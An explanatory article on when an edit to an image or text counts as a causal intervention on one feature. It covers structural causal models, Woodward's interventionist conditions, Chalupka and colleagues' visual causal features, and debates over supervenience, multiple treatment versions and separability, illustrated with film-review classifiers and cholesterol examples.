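# What counts as a valid intervention on a single feature of an image or text

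## What is an intervention on one feature of an image or a text?

Researchers often change one feature of an image or a text to find out what a classifier, a language model or a person responds to. A feature here is a property that one could compute from the pixels or the words, such as the shape of an object or the sentiment of a review. As in a controlled experiment, if only the sentiment changed, then any difference in the response is due to the sentiment. But the features of an image or a text share the same pixels or words, they influence one another, and some overlap by definition, so it is often unclear what it would mean to change just one. Since about 2019, people who study classifiers have used causal inference, the theory of how to work out the effects of actions, to decide when a constructed image or text is a proper experiment on the intended feature.

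Suppose a classifier that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones was trained on reviews in which the critics pan every horror film and praise every comedy. It makes no mistakes on new reviews from the same critics. It may have learned to recognise sentiment or topic, and more reviews of the same kind can't show which, because both rules give the same answers on them. Sentiment and topic are *confounded features* here, meaning that they occur together in the data, so their effects can't be separated using that data alone. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use this pair in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* to make the general point that nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without a case in which one changes and the other stays the same. Writing a glowing review of a horror film provides such a case. If the classifier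 labels it favourable, it was apparently following sentiment, and if it labels it unfavourable, it was apparently following topic.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, ran a test like this on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. They showed the model sixteen labelled reviews, in which favourable film reviews had the label 1 and unfavourable restaurant reviews the label 0. Then they asked it to label 1,200 reviews for which sentiment and subject implied different labels, such as favourable restaurant reviews. GPT-3 mostly labelled them by sentiment. Such reviews already exist, and they are good enough for choosing between two rules specified in advance. They are weaker evidence that sentiment itself determined the labels, since a favourable restaurant review differs from an unfavourable one in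 much besides sentiment.

A review written to order is meant to change only the sentiment of an actual negative review of a horror film. The new version must be favourable, still be about a horror film, and keep everything else that the classifier might use. The writer may call the film "hilarious", a word from the comedy reviews, and then either sentiment or genre could explain a favourable verdict. The new version may also be shorter, and if favourable reviews in the training data tended to be short, length could explain the verdict too.

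### Setting a variable from outside

The standard way to make these demands precise is a *structural causal model*: a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term for whatever the model leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer. Atmospheric pressure moves the needle and brings storms, but the needle has no effect on storms. Suppose that pressure is low on half of all days, that the needle always follows it, and that a storm breaks on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. Someone who sees the needle at "low" should expect a storm with probability 0.8, but if they push it there with a finger, they should expect one with probability 0.45, the average over all days.

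In the model, pushing the needle means replacing the needle's equation with "needle = low" and leaving the equations for pressure and storms unchanged. This is an *intervention*. The variable's usual causes no longer determine it, and any other changes happen only through it. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work made this framework standard, writes this as do(needle = low). In this notation, P(storm | needle = low) is 0.8, and P(storm | do(needle = low)) is 0.45.

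Three equations describe the film reviews. The first takes the genre from outside the model. The second determines the critic's opinion from the genre, because in this collection the opinion always follows from it. The third determines the text from the genre, the opinion, and a noise term that covers the critic's vocabulary, habits and mood. An intervention on the opinion replaces the second equation with "opinion = favourable", keeps the genre and the noise as they were, and runs the third equation again. The result is the review this critic would have written of this horror film if they had liked it. Because the noise stays the same, the result concerns one particular review. Pearl calls this a counterfactual and ranks it above a claim about the average effect of an intervention, since it takes stronger evidence to support.

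No one can run the third equation for a real critic, but Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built collections of texts for which it can be run. They wrote the equations, for example for job applicants' personal statements, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn each set of values into prose. An invented persona and a narrative template serve as the noise. To produce a counterfactual, they change one value, recompute every value that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again from the same persona and template, with randomness in its word choice switched off. They think the usual practice of asking a person or a language model for a minimal edit only approximates this, because a different process then produces the second text.

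Toker and colleagues have some evidence that the difference matters. One way to estimate how a classifier responds to a feature is to have a language model edit the text, and another is to look up the most similar existing text that has the other value of the feature. Editing did better on an earlier benchmark, where people had written the reference edits. But measured against the regenerated texts, editing had an average error of 0.55, and the best look-up method had 0.34. The regenerated texts are correct only relative to a process that the researchers made up.

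Pearl's operation sets the variable to a new value by stipulation. An edit, however, is any change that a person or program makes to an image or text, whether or not it isolates a feature, and making that change may have side effects. The philosopher James Woodward therefore put conditions on the act of intervening. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, applied here to the horror review, an ideal intervention on sentiment with respect to the classifier's output meets four conditions.

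1. The act alone determines the sentiment. The genre, which used to settle it, no longer does.
2. The act does not affect the output by a route that bypasses the sentiment. The encyclopedia's example of a failure is the placebo effect, where patients recover because someone treated them and the drug itself does nothing. The word "hilarious" is a placebo in this sense.
3. Nothing that prompts the act also affects the output by another route. An experimenter who checks the pressure before setting the needle violates this. So does an editor who rewrites only the short reviews and then compares them with the longer ones left over.
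4. The act leaves the other causes of the output as they were, apart from any through which the sentiment itself works. Topic and length stay the same.

Anyone who decides to make a review favourable easily meets the first condition. When edits fail, they usually fail the second or fourth.

Woodward always defines an intervention on one variable *with respect to* another, so the same edit can be an intervention on sentiment for one classifier and not for another. If an edit to a text's sentiment also adds three exclamation marks, they confound the experiment for a classifier that uses punctuation, but not for one that strips it out first.

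Some philosophers think the four conditions are unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* reports that Reutlinger and Glynn would let a small miracle set the variable and then ask what follows. Woodward replies that without causal information it is unclear where to insert the miracle. Whoever is right about the meaning of causal claims, people who edit reviews can't set a variable by miracle, and they can use the four conditions as a checklist.

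### From the world to the classifier

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) describes a chain of events behind the rating of a restaurant review, starting with a state of the world, somebody's evening at a restaurant. The diner forms opinions about the food, service, ambiance and noise. These opinions shape the review, which a classifier turns into a star rating. The *generating process* is everything that leads up to the review, and *generative factors* are variables in that process that affect the text, such as the diner's opinion of the food. The *input* is the whole review. The *perceiver* is whatever responds to the input, which may be a classifier, a language model or a person.

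In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2026) treat an image as an unknown function of hidden factors such as content and style. They remark that intervening on a single pixel is generally not meaningful. Giving a drug to a cell, for example, changes the cell, which changes many pixels of the microscope image at once.

An experimenter can intervene early in this chain, by serving worse food, or late, by altering the text. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* why the late intervention is much easier to analyse. They distinguish an object's true features from the values entered into an algorithm, though the two are normally the same. When the experimenter enters other values, the causal relations among the true features no longer matter, and the only relevant causal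 fact is that the algorithm's inputs cause its output.

Their smallest example has the same form as the horror and comedy case. Two features always match, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The algorithm returns the first feature and ignores the second. In the observed data, the second feature predicts the output perfectly. If the experimenter sets the second feature by hand and lets the first vary as usual, the average output stays at 1/2 whatever the setting. The choice between these calculations also changes published importance scores. Shapley values, a common way of dividing credit for an output among features, give the ignored feature a score of plus or minus 1/4 when computed from what occurs together in the data, and zero when computed from interventions.

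For a fixed classifier, whose output depends only on its input, every constructed input is trivially an intervention on the whole input, because the person who constructs it alone decides what the classifier receives. This is true of a page of random letters and of a one-word swap. *MindCraft* (2025) describes replacing "great" with "terrible" in a one-line film review as a do-operation on that word, with the rest of the sentence held constant, which is correct as far as the word is concerned.

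The swap is not necessarily an intervention on sentiment. In Janzing and colleagues' example, each feature had its own slot in the algorithm's input, but a review has no slot for sentiment. The classifier receives words, and a reader or another program infers the sentiment from them. The claim that the new words change the sentiment and leave everything else the same needs separate support.

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) include in their model the explicit assumption that one can intervene on a single concept and leave all the others unchanged. Their running example suggests that this is a strong assumption even for features that are separable, meaning that neither determines the other. In an article about Donald Trump, his presence affects the adjectives, the other politicians who appear and probably much else in the wording. They thought it would be very hard, with the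 tools of 2020, to generate a version about someone else that kept the remaining concepts intact, so they altered the classifier's internal representation of the text instead of the text itself.

### Four uses of edits

How much a flawed edit matters depends on what it is used for. In the horror review example, the edit is used to diagnose a trained classifier. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) says that in this setting "the causal system is the predictor itself". Anyone can run a classifier on both versions of a review, whereas no doctor can see the same patient both with and without a treatment. Checking whether the output changed doesn't require knowing the correct label. The survey describes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should make no difference, such as the hospital house style in which a medical note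 is written, and checks that the diagnosis stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should flip the true label, so it does require a view of what the true label is.

"Validity" has a second meaning in research on counterfactual explanations, where a program searches for a minimal change to the input that makes the classifier give a different answer. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) counts the result as valid if the answer changes. By that standard, an edited review that praises a horror film is invalid if the classifier still labels it unfavourable. The same edit may be faultless as a diagnostic test, with the unchanged label as its finding.

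Edits can also go into the training data, to break up the confounding before the classifier learns from it. Each edited input then needs a correct label, so the labeler has to know what the edit changed. Feder and colleagues give the example of changing a text from American to British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether one thinks the place affects what the text is about or only how the writer spells. If annotators decide by intuition, it is hard to know what the classifier has become robust to. Side effects do more lasting damage here than in diagnosis because the classifier can learn them. If all the glowing horror reviews in the training set have exclamation marks, the classifier can learn to rely on the exclamation marks. The survey warns that annotators who rewrite sentences to avoid negation may settle on some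 other telltale habit.

A human reader cannot come fresh to a second version of a text, because they remember the first. The usual remedy is to give different versions to different readers at random and compare averages. Suppose an online forum wants to know whether second-person pronouns make readers report a post as offensive. Posts full of "you" may also be less polite, so the forum needs an edit that changes the pronouns without changing the politeness. Feder and colleagues suggest that randomly assigning texts to readers would take care of such confounding. Random assignment does keep touchy readers from all getting the same posts, but it does not separate the pronouns from the rudeness within a post.

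Finally, some people want to learn about the world from the way a classifier responds. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn against this with the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure makes the model predict more drownings, but ice cream sales don't cause drownings. They prove that a feature with a non-zero average effect on the model's prediction is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, the data mirror the causal structure, no relevant variable is missing, and none of the features is an effect of the outcome. If relevant variables are missing, the method can produce false positives, and in some cases the inference fails altogether. These conditions are strict even for tables of well-defined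 variables, and for features of a text there are also doubts about whether the edit is valid.

Abraham and colleagues distinguish a change's effect on a classifier from its effect in the world. They had crowdworkers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect of the meal changed, which gave 15,089 texts in all, and other crowdworkers rated each text from one to five stars. In their toy example, a review with excellent lobster, excellent decor and a rude waiter gets four stars, and the version with terrible lobster gets two. They call this two-star drop the real-world effect of the food, and the change in a classifier's output on the same pair is the effect on the classifier. The term "real-world" is too strong, because the ratings come from people who only read about the meal.

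The collections of Toker and colleagues allow a stricter comparison, because the equations fix the true effect. They score an effect by adding up the changes in the probabilities of the possible labels. When the applicant's age changes, the quality label in the generating process shifts by 0.913 on this scale, and GPT-4o's assessment of the applicant shifts by only 0.355. An analyst who used GPT-4o's responses to estimate the effect of age in that process would get well under half the true value. Toker and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's low sensitivity to age, race and gender to training meant to reduce its bias.

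## When does changing pixels or words count as changing a feature?

An editor can change the sentiment of a review only by changing its words, so we need a rule for when new words count as an intervention on the sentiment. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt proposed one in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014). They developed it for images, where the editor changes pixels, but they think it works equally well for anything made up of many small variables that an experimenter can manipulate. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025), for example, applies their definitions to social data.

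Their main example uses small black-and-white images that may contain a horizontal bar (a complete row of black pixels) or a vertical bar (a complete column). The image has a vertical bar if a first hidden coin toss lands heads, and a horizontal bar if a second does. A perceiver sees the image and either responds or doesn't. A horizontal bar makes a response more likely. So does heads on the first toss, but not through its effect on the image. The vertical bar therefore predicts the response without influencing it.

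Suppose the perceiver responds 10% of the time when there is no horizontal bar and the first coin shows tails. A horizontal bar alone raises this to 40%, heads alone to 50%, and both together to 80%. The response rate for an image then depends on whether it occurred naturally or an editor made it.

| Image contains | Response rate if it occurred naturally | Response rate if an editor made it |
|---|---|---|
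| No bar | 10% | 30% |
| Vertical bar only | 50% | 30% |
| Horizontal bar only | 40% | 60% |
| Both bars | 80% | 60% |

Adding a vertical bar to an image does not affect the coin, which still shows heads half the time. The rate is therefore 30% (the average of 10% and 50%) for every edited image without a horizontal bar, and 60% (the average of 40% and 80%) for every edited image with one.

Chalupka and colleagues write man(I = i) for this kind of editing, which changes the image to i and changes nothing outside it. They group images in two ways. The *observational partition* groups images with the same P(T | I = i), the probability of the perceiver's response T when the image occurs naturally. The *causal partition* groups images with the same P(T | man(I = i)), the probability of that response when an editor has made the image. In the example, the observational partition has four groups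 and the causal partition has two.

The *visual cause*, C, is a variable with a different value for each group in the causal partition. In this example, it indicates whether the image contains a horizontal bar. The *spurious correlate*, S, distinguishes the observational groups within the same causal group, and here it indicates whether the image contains a vertical bar. Together, C and S contain all the information in the image about the response.

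This construction works only if all the images in each observational group belong to the same causal group. Chalupka and colleagues prove that this is true for almost all the probability distributions that produce a given observational partition. The exceptions require a coincidence. For example, if heads alone raised the response rate to 40% instead of 50%, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would get the same natural response rate. They would share an observational group, even though producing them by editing would lead to different response rates. Without such coincidences, an experimenter needs to test only one edited image from each observational group to learn the effect of the others in that group.

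Chalupka and colleagues define an intervention on a feature, do(C = c′), as replacing the image with one in which C has the new value c′ and S keeps the value it had before. In an image with a vertical bar and no horizontal one, blackening a complete row counts as an intervention on the horizontal bar only if the vertical bar stays intact, although the perceiver would respond 60% of the time whether or not the vertical bar is broken up.

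Here, "all else equal" requires only that S stay the same, although it usually means that everything else does. The editor may scatter or erase any black pixels outside the two bars, because those pixels don't affect the response and so can't explain a change in it. As in Woodward's account, though, the same edit can be an intervention for one perceiver and not for another.

The definition has a gap because the values of S only distinguish observational groups within one causal group, and Chalupka and colleagues let their order be arbitrary. Images with a vertical bar could have S = 1 in the causal group without a horizontal bar and S = 2 in the group with one. Adding a horizontal bar while keeping S constant would then require adding or removing a vertical bar too. To prevent this, someone has to match the numbers across causal groups. Ordering the observational groups by their natural response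 rate works in this example, but it would fail if heads made a response more likely without a horizontal bar and less likely with one.

For a trained classifier, S has only one value and can be ignored. The example needs S because the first coin affects the response by a route outside the image. A trained classifier's output depends only on its input, so a text gets the same output whether a critic or an editor wrote it, and the two partitions coincide. Any edit that changes C is then an intervention on C. Since C is defined as whatever distinguishes texts with different outputs, turning a negative review of a horror film into a rave about a comedy would count if it changed the classifier's verdict. This standard is no stricter than the one in research on counterfactual explanations, where an edit is valid if it changes the answer. To study sentiment in particular, a researcher has to name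 sentiment and topic as two features and choose to hold the topic fixed.

A constant S also does not prove that there is no outside route. Chalupka and colleagues give the example of an image that can only be all black or all white, where a hidden cause affects both the image and the response. Both partitions divide the images into the same two groups, so S is constant. But the response rate for a naturally black image differs from the rate for an image that an editor has made black.

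### Why the pixels cannot stay fixed

Woodward's conditions require an intervention to leave the other causes of the response unchanged. The pixels of an image are causes of the response, and adding a bar changes pixels. Chalupka and colleagues explain that pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than causing them. A cause and its effect can vary independently to some extent, but by definition no one can manipulate a feature without manipulating the pixels. They therefore use separate notation for the two levels, with man for replacing an image and do for interventions on C and S.

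Many philosophers think the mind *supervenes* on the brain, meaning that a mental state cannot change unless something physical changes too. In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, Baumgartner argues that this relation is incompatible with Woodward's theory. Features supervene on pixels in the same sense, and the argument carries over to them.

1. A feature causes the response only if there could be an intervention on the feature that changes the response.
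2. That intervention must be statistically independent of every cause of the response whose path to it bypasses the feature.
3. The pixels cause the response. Because they constitute the feature and do not cause it, their path to the response bypasses the feature.
4. Nobody can change the feature without changing the pixels, so anything that changes the feature is correlated with a change in the pixels.
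5. An intervention on the feature is therefore impossible, and the feature does not cause the response.

Leaving the pixels out of the causal model doesn't block the argument, because step 2 covers every cause of the response, whether or not it is in the model. If the argument were sound, no perceiver would respond to a shape or a sentiment. Baumgartner doesn't believe the parallel conclusion about minds, and takes the argument to show that one of its premises is false. The false premise may be Woodward's definition of causation, or the assumption that the higher-level property is distinct from whatever constitutes it. Applying Woodward's definition only where interventions are possible would block the argument, but the theory would then offer no way to test whether a supervening property has effects.

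Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that arguments of this kind are mistaken about what an experimenter should hold fixed. Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, quotes the revised conditions from the version published in 2015. They still cover variables that are causally connected to or correlated with the cause and the outcome, but they exempt variables connected to them by supervenience or definition. Under these conditions, someone who adds a horizontal bar is allowed to change the pixels that make it up.

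Woodward defends the exemption with an example about cholesterol. Low-density cholesterol (LDL) raises the risk of heart disease, high-density cholesterol (HDL) lowers it, and total cholesterol is the sum of the two. If someone tested LDL while holding both HDL and the total fixed, LDL couldn't change at all, and they would have to conclude that it has no effect on the heart. It makes more sense to let the total vary. Similarly, Woodward thinks that if a property can't change while the basis it supervenes on stays the same, we learn nothing about the property's effects by asking what would happen if it did.

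Woodward also considers a stricter policy of keeping such variables out of the same causal graph. Under this policy, the variables in a graph must be *independently fixable*, meaning that each can be set to any of its values whatever the values of the others. The horizontal and vertical bars pass this test, since images exist with all four combinations, but a horizontal bar and the pixels of the image do not. Chalupka and colleagues' definition of an intervention satisfies both of Woodward's policies in this example, because their final model contains only C, S and T, without the pixels, and the editor holds fixed S, which can vary separately from C. They grant that sometimes no image combines the new value of C with the old value of S, as can happen when two features overlap by definition.

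Baetu raises two objections to Woodward's reply. First, if a property and its basis always change together, we can't tell from the experiment which of them produced the result, and no argument about what is legitimate to control for can remove that confounding. Second, the equation for total cholesterol is either just a definition, from which we learn nothing about the body, or a hypothesis that all the cholesterol in the blood comes in these two forms, which someone has to test. Baetu adds that neuroscientists have evidence that brain activity affects mental states but none that mental states supervene on it.

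These objections are much weaker against edits to images. Chalupka and colleagues define a horizontal bar as a complete row of black pixels, which a program can check for, so attributing an effect to the bar is the same as attributing it to the black row. The competing explanations are other features that change along with the bar. Blackening ten pixels also makes the image darker, but an experimenter can rule out darkness as the explanation by whitening ten pixels elsewhere. Sentiment is harder because no agreed function computes it from the words, and people may disagree about whether a given word is part of the sentiment or a side effect of the edit.

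The philosophical dispute continues, and Gebharter (2024) cites ten contributions to it since 2010. But experimenters need not wait for it to be settled if they state which edits count as interventions on which feature. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that we need some such interpretation of actions as interventions to avoid an infinite regress.

### One feature, many edits

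A definition that ignores most of the pixels allows many edits. A three-by-three pixel grid can show 512 different images. Of these, 265 contain no bar, and 78 contain a horizontal bar but no vertical one. To add a horizontal bar to one of the 265, an editor may turn it into any of the 78. Each result is a *version* of the same edit.

All 78 versions have the same effect on the response rate by definition, because two images have the same value of C only if the perceiver is equally likely to respond to each once an editor has made it. If some horizontal bars had more effect than others, they would belong to different causal groups, and C would have more than two values.

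The drawback of this guarantee is that C may not match any feature a researcher had in mind. The classifier responds to C whenever it responds to anything at all, so the useful question is whether C is the sentiment, and the theory does not establish this. C may also combine several features. In a neuroscience example in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), the overall cause breaks down into two subsidiary causes, one of which is the presence of a horizontal bar.

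The guarantee also covers only averages. Suppose half of readers are horror fans, and one version of a review persuades 80% of the fans and 20% of the others, while a second version does the reverse. Both versions persuade 50% of readers overall, so they have the same value of C, even though the version a particular reader sees still matters a good deal.

Features that people have named, such as sentiment or shape, don't have even this limited guarantee. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate the problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, again with total cholesterol. In their invented figures, HDL and LDL can each be high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" if exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if only LDL is high and 0.1 if only HDL is high. Their figures imply a probability of 0.48 for the whole population. Setting someone's total cholesterol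 to medium could therefore raise their risk by about two thirds or cut it by about four fifths.

A randomised trial would not reveal this. If the drug in the trial works by changing LDL, the trial measures the effect of reaching a medium total cholesterol in that way. The results would not show that another drug could reach the same total and have the opposite effect. The same problem arises when someone picks negative reviews at random and makes them favourable by always calling the film "hilarious". Random selection ensures that the edited reviews resemble the others at the start, but it does not show how the classifier would have treated "superb".

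Spirtes and Scheines also change the figures so that both ways of reaching a medium total give the same 0.3 probability of heart disease. Setting total cholesterol to medium then has a single effect on heart disease. Its effect on another disease in the example, which HDL causes, is still ambiguous, because the probability of that disease is 0.9 if the high component is HDL and 0.2 if it is LDL. Similarly, two favourable versions of a review may be interchangeable for one classifier but not for another.

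Epidemiologists have a name for the assumption that versions do not matter: *treatment variation irrelevance*. In the plain wording of *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, an exposure has the same effect on an individual regardless of how they came to be exposed. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write it as

Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k′) for every individual j and all versions k and k′ of treatment a.

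Here Y_j(a, k) is the outcome for individual j under treatment a in version k. For edited reviews, j is the original review, a is "make it favourable", k is one way of doing so, and Y is the classifier's output. The formula requires each individual to have the same outcome under every version, which is stricter than Chalupka and colleagues' condition on average response rates. Some perceivers, such as language models that choose their words partly at random, have no single outcome to compare. VanderWeele (2018) allows for this in the eAppendix for *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework* by letting each individual have a unique distribution of outcomes instead of a unique value.

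This assumption is easy to test for a classifier. The experimenter can write ten favourable versions of one review and check whether the classifier gives them all the same output. Any disagreement shows that the assumption is false for that classifier, but agreement supports it only for the kinds of version the experimenter thought of.

Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, distinguishes two reasons why experiments on the same variable can disagree. First, some of the interventions may not have been ideal. If one laboratory's favourable reviews are also shorter, that alone may make its results differ from another's, and sentiment may still have a definite effect. Second, the variable may be *heterogeneous*, as total cholesterol is, so that even ideal interventions on it give different results. Adjusting for confounders does not help in this case, because changing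 total cholesterol while holding HDL fixed just means changing LDL, so the experiment no longer tests the effect of total cholesterol.

Dong argues that tolerating some heterogeneity may be better than switching to finer variables, because coarse ones are often easier to measure and describe patterns that hold more widely. A researcher can also keep the coarse feature and specify how often each version occurs. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a patient who can't choose their surgeon may reasonably want to know the average effect of surgery across the surgeons who might operate. That average depends on how likely each surgeon is to operate. Similarly, with Spirtes and Scheines's original figures, the probability of heart disease is 0.275 if a drug produces medium total cholesterol through high HDL in three quarters of patients and through high LDL in the rest. If the proportions are reversed,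 the probability is 0.625.

Researchers who study causal models at several levels of detail have reached a similar view. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that one high-level intervention may have several compatible low-level ones, and describes a way to measure how far a high-level model is from being a valid summary of the low-level one. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) handles the ambiguity by assigning a particular probability distribution over the low-level versions. It rejects reporting only the highest or lowest possible effect, on the grounds that these choices are somewhat arbitrary and that practitioners are unlikely to mean either.

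For edited texts, the people or programs that do the editing usually determine the mixture, and few researchers state it. For example, Abraham and colleagues measured average effects over the rewrites that their crowdworkers wrote. Other writers, or a language model, might produce a different mixture and so a different average. The same goes for the many possible rewordings of a prompt.

### Choosing the closest edit

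A common way to choose among the versions is to make the smallest change that gives the feature its new value. Chalupka and colleagues formalise this as the *manipulator function*, which takes an image, a desired value of C and a measure of distance between images, and returns the closest image with that value. They want the closest image because a small edit is less likely to disturb S. They call this a heuristic, and note that the function does not check whether S has stayed the same.

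Their own example shows how the rule can fail. Take a ten-by-ten image in which a horizontal bar fills one complete row and a vertical bar fills one complete column. Whitening any one of the ten pixels in the row removes the horizontal bar. Nine of these edits leave the vertical bar intact, but whitening the pixel where the bars cross removes both. All ten results are one pixel away from the original, so the rule does not favour the nine valid edits over the invalid one. The rule has the same weakness when applied to word swaps. Replacing "dreadful" with "superb" and replacing it with "hilarious", the word from the comedy reviews, are both one-word edits.

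The quality of the edits also depends on the distance measure, a choice Chalupka and colleagues call crucial. They use Euclidean distance between pixel values. By that measure, removing a horizontal bar by whitening one pixel is a much smaller change than moving the bar down a row, which alters twenty pixels in an otherwise white ten-by-ten image. A person might well judge the opposite, since a row with one gap still looks like a bar but is no longer one by the definition. Chalupka and colleagues mention alternatives, such as distances in a representation that a neural network has learned. But if the measure gives little weight to some feature, the closest edit may change that feature a lot.

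Using the manipulator function also requires knowing C, which in practice an experimenter has to learn from examples. Chalupka and colleagues did this with a small neural network on images of the two bars. They first trained the network to predict the causal group of an image. They then searched for small changes to randomly chosen images that made the network predict the desired group. They checked the true effect of each altered image, added the results to the training data, and trained the network again. At first almost 40% of the edits failed, meaning that the network predicted a change in the response but none occurred. After twenty rounds the error was about 6%.

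The fall in error from 40% to 6% is good evidence that the procedure had learned what C was. It is weaker evidence that the edits were interventions as Chalupka and colleagues define them, because the error score compares only the desired value of C with the actual one. An edit that added a horizontal bar and destroyed a vertical one would have counted as a success. The researchers report that the trained procedure ignored the vertical bar and preserved irrelevant pixels much better than at the start, but they give no figure for how often S stayed the same.

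In the experiment with bars, the average size of the edits hardly changed as the error fell. Chalupka and colleagues repeated the experiment with handwritten digits, where the task was to make an image look like a different digit to human annotators. Each round produced 10,000 altered images, and five people labelled each one. This time the edits became larger as the error fell, because turning a 9 into a 0 that people recognise means redrawing whole strokes. The smaller edits in the early rounds had often changed the network's prediction without changing what people saw.

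## When are two features separable enough to change one alone?

An editor can make a negative review of a horror film favourable without changing its topic only if a text can be both favourable and about a horror film. Whether such a text exists depends on why negative sentiment and horror films usually go together, which can happen for four different reasons.

Two features may just be *correlated*. For example, most critics in a collection may dislike horror films, but occasionally a critic praises one. Or the features may *always occur together in the data*, because every critic in the collection happens to pan every horror film, though someone else could still praise one.

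A *physical law* may tie features together. In an outdoor photograph, the height of the sun determines the length of a person's shadow on level ground, so no camera will record a long shadow under a high midday sun. But anyone with image-editing software can add one, because the law applies to the scene and not to the pixels. Similarly, a writer can describe water boiling at 40 degrees at sea level. Being able to create such an impossible scene doesn't settle whether a response to it is informative.

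Finally, features may *overlap by definition*. For example, a writer cannot mention a cat in a review without mentioning an animal. Only this kind of tie can make it impossible to change one feature alone. The other kinds make the edited version rare, unfamiliar or unrealistic.

Structural causal models also have trouble with variables that are related by definition. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, point out that a standard model can't include LDL, HDL and total cholesterol together, because it would allow interventions that set LDL and HDL to 100 each and the total to 150. They extend the models with constraints that exclude such settings, and with a new kind of intervention that disconnects a variable from its causal equation. Leaving LDL and HDL out of the model doesn't always solve the problem. *What is causal about causal models and representations?*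 gives an example in which total cholesterol and heart disease alone have no causal model that is valid for the interventions in question.

### Three collections of reviews

Suppose that, of 1,000 reviews, 480 pan a horror film, 20 praise a horror film, 20 pan a comedy and 480 praise a comedy. The correlation between topic and sentiment is 0.92, but an editor can still change only the sentiment, and the 20 favourable horror reviews show what the result might look like. With only 20 such reviews, however, estimates of a classifier's behaviour on them are imprecise. If it labels half of them favourable, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 28% to 72%. Rewriting the 480 negative horror reviews as favourable ones can make the interval much narrower.

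Suppose that the collection consists of 500 negative reviews of horror films and 500 positive reviews of comedies. The correlation between genre and sentiment is 1, so the two features are completely confounded. Someone can still change the sentiment alone by writing a favourable review of a horror film, although the collection has no example to copy. The lack of examples doesn't even prove that these critics never praise horror. If they praised one horror film in 200, there would still be an 8% chance of finding no praise in 500 reviews.

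Suppose that, of 1,000 reviews, 750 mention no animal, 150 mention an animal but no cat, and 100 mention a cat. No review mentions a cat without mentioning an animal, and none would in a larger collection, because a cat is an animal. The features "mentions a cat" and "mentions an animal" therefore fail Woodward's test of independent fixability, but many edits can still change one feature alone.

| Original review | Change only "mentions a cat" | Change only "mentions an animal" |
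|---|---|---|
| No animal (750) | Impossible, since a new cat is a new animal | Add a dog |
| An animal but no cat (150) | Add a cat | Remove the animal |
| A cat (100) | Replace the cat with a dog | Impossible, since the cat would have to go too |

An editor can change "mentions a cat" alone in 250 of the reviews and "mentions an animal" alone in 900. The 250 reviews already mention an animal, so a researcher can use them to measure how mentioning a cat affects a classifier's response. The other 750 mention no animal, so adding a cat would also add an animal, and it makes no sense to ask how the classifier would respond to a change in "mentions a cat" alone.

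### The separability assumption

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give a formal condition for when one feature can be changed alone. They want to estimate, for example, how much a military background in a politician's biography affects readers' ratings of the politician. For a text x in the set of possible texts 𝒳, they write g_T(x) for the feature under study, which is 1 if the biography mentions military service and 0 otherwise. They write g_U(x) for the *confounding features*, meaning all other features that influence the outcome.

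Their *separability assumption* starts with the condition that reader i's response depends on the text only through these features:

Y_i(x) = Y_i(g_T(x), g_U(x)) for every text x in 𝒳.

It then adds two requirements (with simpler letters here for the auxiliary functions).

1. There is no function h such that g_T(x) = h(g_U(x)) for some x in 𝒳.
2. There are no functions r and k such that g_U(x) = k(g_T(x), r(x)) for all x in 𝒳, and k(1, r(x′)) ≠ k(0, r(x′)) for some x′ in 𝒳.

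Roughly, the other features must not determine whether the biography mentions military service, and mentioning military service must not change the other features. The function r stands for anything else about the text that might help determine them.

The assumption implies *overlap*, which means that P(T = t | U = u) is above zero for both values of T and every value of U. Whatever the other features are, some texts have the feature under study and some lack it. Imai and Nakamura prove this by contradiction. If no horror review were ever favourable, for example, overlap would fail. But then knowing that a review was about a horror film would be enough to determine its sentiment, which the assumption forbids.

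The assumption also implies that the *support*, the set of feature combinations that can occur, contains every pairing of a value of T with a value of U. Imai and Nakamura (2026) prove this in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* by constructing a rule that exploits a missing combination. Suppose the missing combination is a review with a cat but no animal. The rule takes the values of "cat" and "animal" and returns the value of "animal", except that for "cat, no animal" it returns "animal". It is right about every text because no text has that combination. But when the input for "animal" is no, the rule's output changes if "cat" goes from no to yes. The rule therefore makes "animal" a function of "cat" and something else, which the assumption forbids.

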